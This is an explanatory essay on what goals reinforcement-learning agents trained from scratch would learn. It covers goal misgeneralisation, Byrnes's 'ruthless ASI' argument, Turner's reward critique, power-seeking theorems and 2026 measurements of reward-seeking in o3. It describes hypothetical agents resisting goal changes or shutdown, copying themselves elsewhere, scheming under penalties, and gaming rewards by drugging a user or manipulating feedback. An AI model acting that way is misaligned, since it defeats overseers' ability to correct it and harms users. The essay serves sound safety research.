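Most of these agents were tested only with partners they had trained alongside. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a 2021 collection of more than 80 test scenarios, puts agents in worlds they know with partners they haven't met. It exposed weaknesses that didn't show up in the agents' training scores, so good behaviour within one group is poor evidence of how an agent will treat strangers.

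### Does more varied training solve the problem?

The CoinRun results suggest varying the training levels as a remedy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how much variety is enough. In one of their games, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner.

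Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in a fraction α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes, so its average loss is at most

α × 1

If α is 0.01, the corner-seeking mouse scores within 0.01 of a perfect average. Training never finds an exactly perfect policy, and stopping within ε of the best average doesn't rule out this mouse if α ≤ ε. Ordinary training therefore allows the mouse to learn the wrong goal, though this doesn't prove that it will.

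Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with training that minimises the agent's worst-case regret, its largest shortfall from the best achievable score. An adversary chooses the mazes, and it is free to choose only mazes where the cheese has moved. The corner-seeking mouse loses up to a full point in these, however rare they were originally. The researchers proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum must also score within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes, so in theory this training rules out the wrong goal.

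They tested both approaches in three games, with α ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1:

| Game | Ordinary random training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Needed about 10% unusual levels | All versions worked at 1%, some at less |
| Cheese on a dish | Needed about 1% | Worked with fewer |
| Keys and Chests | Needed about 10% | Depended on how well the method estimated regret |

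The most advanced method succeeded at every α above zero when the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level. With estimated scores, it did worse than ordinary random training in Keys and Chests. The agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much the agent could improve there.

When α was zero, the adversary had no unusual levels to select and could succeed only by editing ordinary levels into unusual ones. The theorem has the same limit, because it covers only levels that the adversary can reach. It also assumes that the reward is correct in every rare level, but those are the cases designers are most likely to have overlooked. If the reward is wrong there, a search for high regret will train the agent thoroughly on the mistake.

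More varied training therefore removes the confusions it covers, but not those that depend on something it never varied. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurants when its user wants to see friends. Its designers could have varied the restaurants widely without thinking to include a pandemic. Worlds such as XLand would expose many more false goals than a single game, but all XLand tasks have the same physics and the same kinds of goal.

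Variety can also make the remaining errors more serious. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a learned idea of what is good. If that idea is wrong, a better model of the world helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

Another approach is to let the agent keep learning after its surroundings change. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an algorithm called ACE generalised correctly when it continued to learn, without reward information, in levels where the coin had been moved. The agent doesn't need a correct reward in unusual levels, but it still has to encounter those levels.

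### Are these really preferences?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents' behaviour outside their training conditions was not simply erratic. They trained 298 small agents from scratch to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each containing a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts.

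They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a cross scores 2, a ring 1 and a diamond 0, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time and the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Some agents trained without a second, unrewarded object in the maze, so they never had to choose between objects, and nothing in training required their preferences to be so consistent. For these agents, scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.7% of the other pairs.

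An agent that learned to seek diamonds and then crosses typically still valued diamonds afterwards, although they no longer brought any reward. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second target's new features. Brown and Young predicted much of this with a model that had ten changing quantities per agent, compared with 4.8 million weights in the agent's network. A version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect.

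The features an agent will learn to pursue are harder to predict across experiments. Brown and Young's agents usually gave more weight to shape than to colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time.

"Preference" here describes a pattern of choices. Shah and colleagues define an agent as having a goal if its behaviour can be described as achieving it, whether or not the network represents that goal or has anything like a desire. Knowing the pattern is enough to predict which object a maze agent will approach, but not whether the agent would look for a new route to its goal if the usual one were blocked, or give up the goal if it learned that its designers had meant something else.

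Experiments on small agents can't answer those questions, because such agents can't represent their designers or their own training. Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. Their results make it less likely that a more capable agent trained from scratch would have no stable goals, but they can't show whether its goals would be as simple as reaching a cross, or whether an agent that understood its situation would let anyone find out its goals.

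## What would a far more capable agent of this kind want?

A far more capable agent trained from scratch would probably want whatever had earned it reward in training, or something that usually came along with it. It would have no reason to care about people for their own sake unless its reward had given it one. Nobody has built such an agent, so the case rests mostly on argument, though a theorem about ideal agents and some recent experiments on language models help to test it.

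### Byrnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sets out the case in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and more briefly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Byrnes considers an agent that learns a value function and plans with a world model. DreamerV3 is broadly this kind of agent, but he expects future algorithms to be vastly more powerful.

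Byrnes argues that an AI that founded and ran a successful company would have to take a long series of actions that random choice would practically never produce, so something must explain how it finds them. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate people who know how to do such things, or it may want a certain result and search for actions that lead to it, which he calls consequentialism.

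Byrnes thinks language models rely mainly on imitation. Pretraining turns other people's behavior directly into the model's behavior, and the model needs no motive to copy. He argues that human brains have nothing like this. Hearing a sentence helps a listener predict sounds, but saying it requires commands to the mouth and throat, and there is no simple way to convert those predictions into commands. People imitate each other because they want to. For example, they are more likely to take up skateboarding if somebody they admire does it, and less likely if somebody they despise does.

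A language model acquires human desires and habits along with human skills, because those desires shape the behaviour it learns to predict. Byrnes uses made-up figures to illustrate how much pretraining contributes. An untrained network might produce a certain difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, and the same model after all its RL with probability 30%. Pretraining then multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and RL by only 300. Even if these guesses are roughly right, a small amount of further training can still change a model's character a great deal, as it did when GPT-4o was trained on insecure code.

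An agent trained from scratch has to get its motives from something other than imitating humans. Byrnes imagines an agent watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and come away with ice cream. The agent learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and perhaps also what Ahmed wants and believes. But it learns nothing about what it ought to do, so this won't make it want to join the queue unless it already wants ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's feelings better wouldn't change this, since hunters also try to understand the animals they are about to kill.

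Most people react to Ahmed differently. They may feel sorry for him if he looks sad, or want to do what others are doing. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which he regards as part of the reward function that evolution built into the brain. An artificial agent has only the reward function its designers give it. If that function contains no concern for people, the agent will treat them like any other complicated object that can help or hinder it.

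Such an agent could still be pleasant to deal with. If cooperating with people is in its interest in 95% of situations, it will cooperate in those. In the other 5%, someone with ordinary social instincts would often cooperate anyway, but the agent would have no reason to. This is what Byrnes means by "ruthless", and it doesn't require the agent to hate anyone or enjoy causing harm.

Punishing bad behaviour doesn't easily solve the problem. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that rewards based on outward behaviour lead an agent to pretend to be cooperative while it looks for chances to misbehave. A penalty for lying, for example, can teach it to avoid getting caught. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he makes a similar complaint about Silver and Sutton's plan for agents that learn from experience. He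 agrees with them that powerful future AI may have more in common with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, than with language models, but disagrees that anyone already knows how to make such AI obey people or care about them.

The argument that watching people gives an agent no motive to act like them is convincing. It also fits DeepMind's route-following agents, which copied a misleading partner as readily as a helpful one. But an indifferent agent is dangerous only if it also acts in the wider world, can gain something by harming people, and plans well enough to do it. AlphaZero is indifferent to everybody without being dangerous, and Byrnes says he is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips.

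### Would it want reward itself?

It is tempting to assume that an agent trained to maximise reward will want reward. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued against this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In simple RL algorithms, training changes the policy's weights θ by

Δθ = α(R − v)∇ln π(a | s)

where R is the return, v is the return the agent expected, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The last part is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more likely in situation s. The reward determines how far the weights move, and in which direction, but it needn't be anything the agent perceives or thinks about. XLand's first agents never received it as an input at all.

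Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognising trash and picking it up. Later, the robot works out that the button affects its training. Turner questions whether it would then want to press the button itself, because the decisions that reward has strengthened were about trash. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about buttons, and less trash would end up in the can.

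He also answers the argument that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and no other object around is red, training selects equally for seeking reward, the object or red things. Similarly, the CoinRun agents could get reward in training by seeking the coin or by going right, and they learned to go right.

A small experiment in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) shows how an agent's goal can change while its reward function stays the same. The agent had to find cheese that was in the top left corner of a grid in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first it moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it could. In the final phase it went straight to the cheese wherever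 it was. As Turner would expect, the agent first learned something that was only correlated with reward, but further training corrected this. A much more capable agent that valued corners might understand what further training would do to it and try to prevent the correction.

Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay concerns only agents trained without a world model. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, the writer Gwern argued that many other RL algorithms do make reward the target. For example, a DreamerV3-style agent practises on rewards predicted by its world model. If that model correctly predicted that pressing the button would bring reward, the policy could learn in imagination to press it, even if the agent had never touched the button in reality.

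Byrnes takes a middle position. The agents he describes judge plans with a learned value function, which usually resembles the reward function but can be wrong about unfamiliar plans. If the agent tries such a plan and keeps learning, the actual reward corrects the mistake. But the correction may come too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function. It never comes if the agent avoids the experience, as people avoid a drug because they don't want to become addicted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly holds that reward shapes an agent's goals, but that those goals ultimately depend on the concepts the agent has learned.

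Turner's argument refutes the claim that an agent must want reward because RL trained it, but it weakens Byrnes's conclusion much less. As Byrnes replies, an agent can want something other than its exact reward, make mistakes and have inconsistent preferences, and still not care whether people live or die. For example, a robot that loves putting trash in cans cares no more about people than one that loves reward.

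### Many values instead of one

In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope developed a related view called shard theory, which holds that reward builds up many separate values, or "shards", each of which influences behaviour in particular circumstances. A person might have one shard that activates when a friend is upset and another that activates near a pizza. An agent trained to help people in many situations might likewise acquire some real concern for them, among other values, and a capable agent would try to protect that concern along with the rest.

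This way of thinking is still in use. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing language models by the computations that influence their actions, and quotes Turner's example of a trash-grabbing robot. Some evidence from agents trained from scratch also fits it. Brown and Young's maze agents typically kept valuing diamonds after training switched to rewarding crosses.

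Byrnes replies that a mixture helps only if concern for people is part of it. An AI that wants paperclips, staples and other office supplies is no safer than one that wants only paperclips. He doubts that ordinary rewards would produce that concern. An agent rewarded whenever its supervisor smiles is more likely to end up wanting smiles than wanting to be kind, because the smile is easier to recognise than the supervisor's welfare and comes immediately before the reward. He also thinks shard theorists have mostly been thinking of agents that don't plan.

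How values would form in a powerful planner is an open question, but starting from scratch makes the hopeful version of shard theory less likely. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" effects, in which an agent's starting point influences what RL strengthens. RL can build on the many helpful habits a pretrained model already has, whereas an agent with random weights starts with none and would have to discover every form of kindness by chance.

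Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could have preferences about how it acts as well as about results, as a person can want to be a good friend and put great ingenuity into being one. Some other pessimists disagree and expect an AI's desire for results to crowd out everything else. But Byrnes claims that nobody yet knows how to create preferences about how to act through RL, so a superintelligence won't have them by default.

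### An agent that takes its goal from people

Another objection is that a goal-conditioned agent like XLand's has no lasting goal. If the goal in its input is to be near a yellow sphere, it looks for the sphere, and if it is given a different goal, it does something else. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what the agent itself wants, and people can control it by choosing its goals.

Byrnes's argument suggests that changing the agent's goal doesn't change how it treats people while pursuing that goal. An agent told to collect as many yellow spheres as possible would have no reason to spare somebody holding one, unless the goal or the rest of its training gave it a reason. People would have to include everything they cared about in every goal.

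The agent might also interfere with changes to its goal. In XLand, a goal stays the same for a whole episode, so training never teaches the agent to let somebody replace it. If the agent is earning a point per step for being near the yellow sphere, and a person is about to enter a different goal with 400 steps left, stopping the person protects up to 400 points towards the current goal. XLand's agents couldn't have formed this plan, because nothing in their world could change their goals, but a much more capable agent in the real world could.

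Training could even produce a lasting preference about which goals to receive. Suppose an agent earns about 850 points when its goal is easy and 300 when it is hard. Getting people to give it an easy goal instead of a hard one would gain it about 550 points each time, but it has a reason to do this only if it cares about its total over many episodes rather than just the current one. The objection is therefore strongest for short, separate tasks in which nobody needs to intervene. For longer work, much depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

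### How far ahead it looks

Small differences in the discount factor γ have large effects on the weight of distant rewards:

| γ | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Approximate planning range | Range at XLand's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004% | 100 steps | 13 seconds |
| 0.997, as in DreamerV3 | 5% | 333 steps | 44 seconds |
| 0.999 | 37% | 1,000 steps | 2 minutes |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 10,000 steps | 22 minutes |

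Suppose an agent can either finish a job now for 1 point or spend 1,000 steps taking over a storeroom and then collect 100 points. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, taking over the storeroom is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004 points, so the best policy is to do the job. With a discount factor of 0.999, it is worth about 37 points, so the best policy is to take over the storeroom. The two agents differ only in their discount factor, not in their reward function or in how much they care about the storeroom's owner.

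The end of an episode also limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeking AI wants high reward on the current episode. It has little to gain from a plan that would take months to work, such as slowly winning influence over its developers. Short episodes and a low γ could therefore make some dangerous plans unattractive.

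These choices control what training favours, which isn't always what the agent learns. An agent that comes to value tidy rooms may value a room that stays tidy for years, because the idea of a tidy room has no 1,000-step limit. Developers also have a strong incentive to build patient agents. Research and business projects last for months, and Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously for years. At one step per second, γ would have to be about 0.9999996 for a reward a month away to keep 37% of its weight. Longer steps would also extend the agent's horizon. If the agent chose among skills that each took an hour, as Sutton's OaK design might allow, a γ of 0.999 would let it plan about six weeks ahead.

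### Would it keep its options open?

A patient agent may have reason to stay switched on and gather resources whatever it ultimately wants, because both are useful for many purposes. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, and Turner and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off permanently or stay on and move to one of three rooms, where it will remain. Four different rewards can be assigned to these final states in 4! = 24 ways, and a room gets the highest reward in 18 of them. If the agent is patient enough for its final state to matter most, the best policy is to stay on in those 18 cases, or 75%. With 99 rooms, the figure would be 99%. Even without a survival instinct, the agent would usually stay on, because most of the goals it could have require it to be on.

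The paper measures the value of having options as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, R(s) is the reward in the current situation s, and V*(s) is the best return the agent could get from there. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. A situation has high power if the agent could do well from it under many reward functions.

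The main theorem covers environments with a certain symmetry, where the long-term outcomes available after one choice include a copy of all those available after another, plus some extra ones. For most reward functions, a sufficiently patient optimal agent will then make the choice that leaves more outcomes available. "Most" here means that if the rewards are shuffled among the situations in every possible way, the choice that leaves more outcomes is optimal at least as often as the other.

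The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent understands completely and a policy that is exactly optimal. Trained agents may not meet these conditions. For example, the agent that DeepMind trained to cut down trees destroyed most of its forests, closing off its own options, before it learned to leave some standing. Turner argues more generally in his essay that proofs of RL finding an optimal policy require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon kill itself.

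The theorem also counts reward functions, whereas designers don't pick one at random and could give the highest reward to being switched off when asked. Turner himself has cautioned against treating the theorem as evidence about what trained agents will do. He and Prasad Tadepalli later proved a version for many agents that aren't optimal, provided that adjusting their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. This version drops the assumption of optimality, but it still counts possible settings without showing which ones training would produce.

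The theorem helps explain why an agent with an ordinary goal might resist being switched off, though it doesn't give the probability that any particular agent would. Designers can also create a desire for resources more directly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. DreamerV3's twelve *Minecraft* rewards did this by including items such as a furnace, which mattered only as a step towards a diamond. If a company rewarded a research agent for raising money as well as for making discoveries, the agent could learn to want money even when it no longer helped research.

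### What the 2026 studies of reward-seeking found

Researchers have begun to test whether RL can make an AI seek the reward itself. So far they have mainly studied language models, which can have beliefs about how somebody will grade them. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. The boat that drove in circles in *CoastRunners* was reward hacking, but it couldn't have been reward-seeking because it had no concept of what was rewarding it. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because it thinks the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

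Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure it. They trained two copies of the same language model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader preferred a certain style of code while its users or developers preferred the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

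grader gap = (how often copy 1 used the style) − (how often copy 2 used it)

If the copies used the style 80% and 30% of the time, the 50-point gap would suggest that they were following the grader. A negative gap would suggest that they were following the users or developers.

The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected its honesty far more in a late version of o3 than in an early one.

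The measurement also gave the expected result on models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. In one, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But the rise in o3 may not be a general result of RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its RL, found no such effect. The models and their training differ, so both findings could be correct.

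Varied training may be part of the explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which, given enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it starts out very rare.

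An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose training has 1,000 rounds, divided equally among several environments, and each time a strategy succeeds, it becomes 1% more common relative to the alternatives. Each environment has a trick that works only there. Seeking reward works in all of them, but starts out one-thousandth as common as each trick.

| Environments | Growth of each trick | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking relative to each trick at the end |
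|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000 times | 21,000 times | 0.001 |
| 2 | 145 times | 21,000 times | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 21,000 times | 7.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 times | 21,000 times | 19 |

This would create a dilemma for anyone training agents in worlds as varied as XLand's. Variety helps to remove false goals such as "go right", which work in only some levels. But if it removes every goal except those that work everywhere, reward itself may be one of the few left.

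An agent trained from scratch would probably reach that point later than a language model, if at all. To seek a grader's approval, an agent must first work out that there is a grader. A language model has read about reward functions before its RL begins, and partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely in such models than he did in 2022. In a sealed simulator, the program that calculates the reward isn't part of the world, so an agent can't discover it or tamper with it. The agent could still learn to pursue the reward number if it received this as an input, as AdA did. An agent that learned in the real world, where people and computers gave it rewards, would have much more opportunity to learn where those rewards came from.

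Traits that nobody rewards can spread even in an agent with no ideas about grading. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level T is

ΔT = Cov(w, T)/w̄

where w is the factor by which training makes a behaviour more or less common, and w̄ is its average. Suppose half of an agent's actions are aggressive, and training multiplies the frequency of aggressive actions by 1.2 and the rest by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and w̄ is 1, so the aggressive share rises from 50% to 60%. The reward function may not mention aggression, which only has to accompany whatever earns reward. The researchers confirmed the pattern with a policy that was just a table of probabilities, without any language. Traits that went along with reward became more common, and those that went against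 it became rarer.

### Dangers that come with a persona

Starting from human text also has dangers, because people write about cruelty, resentment, revenge and evil machines as well as kindness. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Claude's training is unlikely to have rewarded a love of paperclips, so the model was probably filling in the kind of secret an AI in a story would have.

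Marks and colleagues also consider what might happen if the Assistant persona believed people had mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work without its consent. A model that has learned how people respond to mistreatment might then simulate an assistant that resents its developer and sabotages its work. This could happen whether or not the model has any feelings. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues as evidence of such influences. In that study, more descriptions of badly behaved AI in the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

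An agent trained from scratch has never encountered these stories, so it has no villain to imitate. It wouldn't want revenge unless something like revenge had helped it earn reward. Learning to write insecure code wouldn't lead it to praise the enslavement of humanity, as happened with some versions of GPT-4o. It also couldn't become a reward-seeker merely because it had read that clever AIs are supposed to seek reward.

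But many of the dangers in Byrnes's argument don't require malice. DeepMind's apple-gathering agents, which had never read about violence, fired at each other because this got them more apples. Training without human imitation also removes the source of most of the kindness that AI assistants show. That seems a bad tradeoff for an agent powerful enough to do great harm, unless its designers have found another way to make it care about people.

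The advantage of starting with human text might not last. Byrnes asks readers to imagine sealing millions of language models in a virtual world and returning after thousands of years to see whether they have built up new sciences, as humanity did. To do that, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to judge ideas by their results, and that centuries of learning this way would dilute whatever they had learned from people. A commenter on his post objects that people also invented science by learning from results and kept their social instincts, so a sufficiently good imitation of people might do the same. Byrnes answers that language models can imitate a person who knows a subject, but not the process by which people come to understand something entirely new.

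The mathematical proofs of November 2026 are evidence against that answer, because language models helped to find things that nobody had understood before. The proofs are much weaker evidence about character, since a model can prove a theorem without spending years learning from the consequences of its actions. If Byrnes is right about the dilution, a language model that learned from experience for long enough would develop motives much like those of an agent trained from scratch.

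## Could such an agent be made to care about people?

Nobody has yet shown how to make an agent trained from scratch care about people. Its designers could look for a better reward, train the agent alongside others in the hope that it learns to value cooperation, or teach it from human text and behaviour once it is capable. A better reward is the most direct route, but nobody knows what that reward should be. The other two could easily produce an agent that cooperates when that serves its goals, or talks like a kind person, without caring about anyone.

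### A reward that users can correct

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from measurable consequences, of which there are many, including exam results, profits, energy use and hunger. They accept that an agent rewarded by one fixed signal would be hard to direct towards whatever its users want. Their solution has two levels. At the lower level, a neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and combines suitable signals into a reward, which the agent learns to maximise. At the upper level, the user's satisfaction adjusts that network, so the reward can improve.

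In their main example, a user asks the agent to improve their fitness, and the network builds a reward from the user's steps, sleep and heart rate. A simple version would be

r = w₁ · steps + w₂ · sleep + w₃ · heart

where each signal runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent recommends long daily runs. The exhausted user complains, so the upper level changes the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With these invented figures, the agent should then switch to walks and earlier nights, unless it thinks of the third plan:

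| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long daily runs | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Walks and earlier nights | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Fake the steps and drug the user | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third plan comes from Byrnes's reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He suggests that the agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker and use drugs to make the user sleep. If the drugs also slow the heart, this plan maximizes every signal, so it scores highest whatever the weights are. Byrnes imagines an upper level that chooses among 100 signals and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit", because he thinks every available reward would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible.

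Silver's answer relies on people complaining, as a drugged user surely would. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver discusses the AI that covers the world in paperclips. If a system's overall goal were human well-being and it understood signals of distress, he says, it would change what it was optimising as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needs an enormous amount of research. In their essay, Silver and Sutton compare the process to the way people revise the goals they set each other when somebody games the system. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

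But the agent can also influence the feedback. If it cares about the current mix of steps and sleep, it has a reason to keep the user from complaining, because a complaint could change that mix. If it cares about the feedback itself, which Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote as another way to view the scheme, it could threaten or manipulate the user into giving good ratings.

Developers already correct rewards by trial and error. If a boat drives in circles to collect points, they can switch it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to make a lot of money, until agents can anticipate corrections and plan to avoid them. Such an agent could hide what it was doing or copy itself to another computer.

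A commenter on his post suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before AI can become extremely capable. That is plausible for faults that make an agent less useful, such as lying about whether its code works. But an agent that behaved well only until it could safely stop would be just as useful until then, so commercial pressure wouldn't lead developers to find the fault.

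Rewarding the agent only for the next hour's fitness would give it less reason to seize control. Silver's colleagues at DeepMind have studied a related technique called MONA, in which the agent optimises short-term results and people judge whether each step makes sense in the long run. Byrnes agrees that short horizons might help, but they would rule out the agents Silver and Sutton most want to build, which pursue goals for months or years.

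Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies on X in April 2025. Byrnes also quotes a talk in which Sutton asks whether the threat from AIs is real or something people project onto them, given that "They don't even exist yet". This is a reasonable warning against assuming that AI will be hostile, but the agent in the fitness example is indifferent rather than hostile, because it cares only about three numbers.

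Byrnes's examples assume that the agent seeks the highest reward it can get. As Turner argued, RL needn't produce an agent that wants reward, and one that came to value its user's daily walks might never consider using a paint shaker to raise the step count. But the two-level scheme doesn't make the agent any more likely to value the user than the step count.

### Copying the drives behind compassion

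Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists, because the human brain seems to have one. It makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and by his estimate it also gives more than 95% of people social drives that make kindness and fitting in rewarding for their own sake. One is something like a drive to feel liked or admired. For example, a child who has just learned about trains wants to tell a friend, because the friend's excitement is itself a reward.

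It is hard to see how a brain could compute such a reward. A friend's happiness reaches the brain only as patterns of light and sound, and a simple reward for the sight of smiles would also encourage flattery, threats and looking at photographs of smiling strangers. Byrnes suspects that social rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, and calls a reward function of this kind "non-behaviorist". The difference is roughly

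behaviourist: r = f(what happens)

non-behaviourist: r = f(what happens, what the agent is thinking)

Only the second kind could punish a lie that nobody notices, and only if designers could reliably detect one in the network's activity while it was planning. The detector would have to stay reliable as the agent learned, but training might reward the agent for thinking in ways that the detector missed.

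This research is at an early stage. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes wrote that nobody, including him, yet knew how this part of the brain's reward function works. In December 2025 he was still calling for a field of reward function design. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he says he wants to find out which reward functions, if any, would produce agents that people would be glad to live with and that would want to live with people.

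Copying human drives would also cause problems. People feel affection for animals and teddy bears as well as for each other, so an agent with similar drives might direct its affection mainly at other AIs. It might also enjoy status and revenge, as people do. Byrnes points out that programmers could in principle turn each drive up or down, though they might not understand the effects until it was too late. He thinks copying human drives may be the least bad plan available.

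Even ordinary human social drives may not be enough to protect the weaker side when the other is far more powerful. To show why people should worry about AI, Byrnes cites the Europeans who killed or enslaved Native Americans and took what they had, but those Europeans had the same social drives as anybody else.

### Raising agents among other agents

Human compassion evolved in groups, so an artificial version might develop in a society of agents. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the expertise to try this. Kahn reports that the company's science lead, Wojciech Czarnecki, studied agents at DeepMind that had to cooperate or compete, including teams that played capture the flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*.

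However, agents can learn to cooperate without caring about each other. Suppose that two agents each choose whether to share some food or grab it. If both share, each gets 3 points, and if both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single meeting, grabbing earns more whatever the other agent does. Now suppose that after each meeting they have a probability p of meeting again, and that neither will share again after a grab. On average, an agent whose partner is willing to share can expect

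always sharing: 3 / (1 − p)

grabbing: 5 + p / (1 − p)

Sharing earns at least as much as grabbing when p, the chance that the two agents will meet again after each encounter, is 0.5 or more. If p is 0.9, sharing earns 30 points and grabbing earns 14. If p is 0.3, sharing earns 4.3 and grabbing earns 5.4. An agent raised in a close community could therefore learn to share with its neighbours and still gain by robbing a stranger it is unlikely to meet again.

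An agent that cared about others would share with the stranger too. A designer could encourage this with the reward

r = own points + α × partner's points

If α is more than 2/3, sharing is the better choice even in a single meeting. Evolution gave people something like a positive α, at least towards some other people, by selecting among slightly different sets of drives over many generations. Learning within a lifetime changes how a person pursues rewards but leaves their innate drives in place. Agents that grow up in a simulated society go through this learning without the evolution that came before it. A designer writes the agents' reward function, and if it contains no concern for others, social experience won't add any.

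As a human parallel, Byrnes writes that well-meaning psychologists have tried to teach sociopaths to care about other people and have accidentally taught them to fake empathy better. His source is Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which is closer to anecdote than to a controlled study.

On the other hand, agents sometimes come to value a means as an end. The agents trained on Keys and Chests kept collecting keys after they had more than they could use. An agent that had benefited from its partners' goodwill over billions of steps might come to value that goodwill for its own sake. It might also learn to value something simpler, such as partners who don't fight back. And if it kept learning, it would tend to become less kind wherever kindness reduced its reward.

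Designers could also search for the reward function by imitating evolution, as DeepMind has done on a small scale. In the *Quake III* work, published in 2019, Max Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents from scratch while an outer process evolved how much each agent valued events such as picking up a flag, favouring agents that won. In a survey, people who had played alongside these agents rated them as more collaborative than human players. In a 2018 DeepMind study, Jane Wang and colleagues evolved agents' internal rewards in games where selfishness harms the group. They found that evolution could produce drives that led to cooperation under suitable conditions, for example when cooperative agents were matched with each other.

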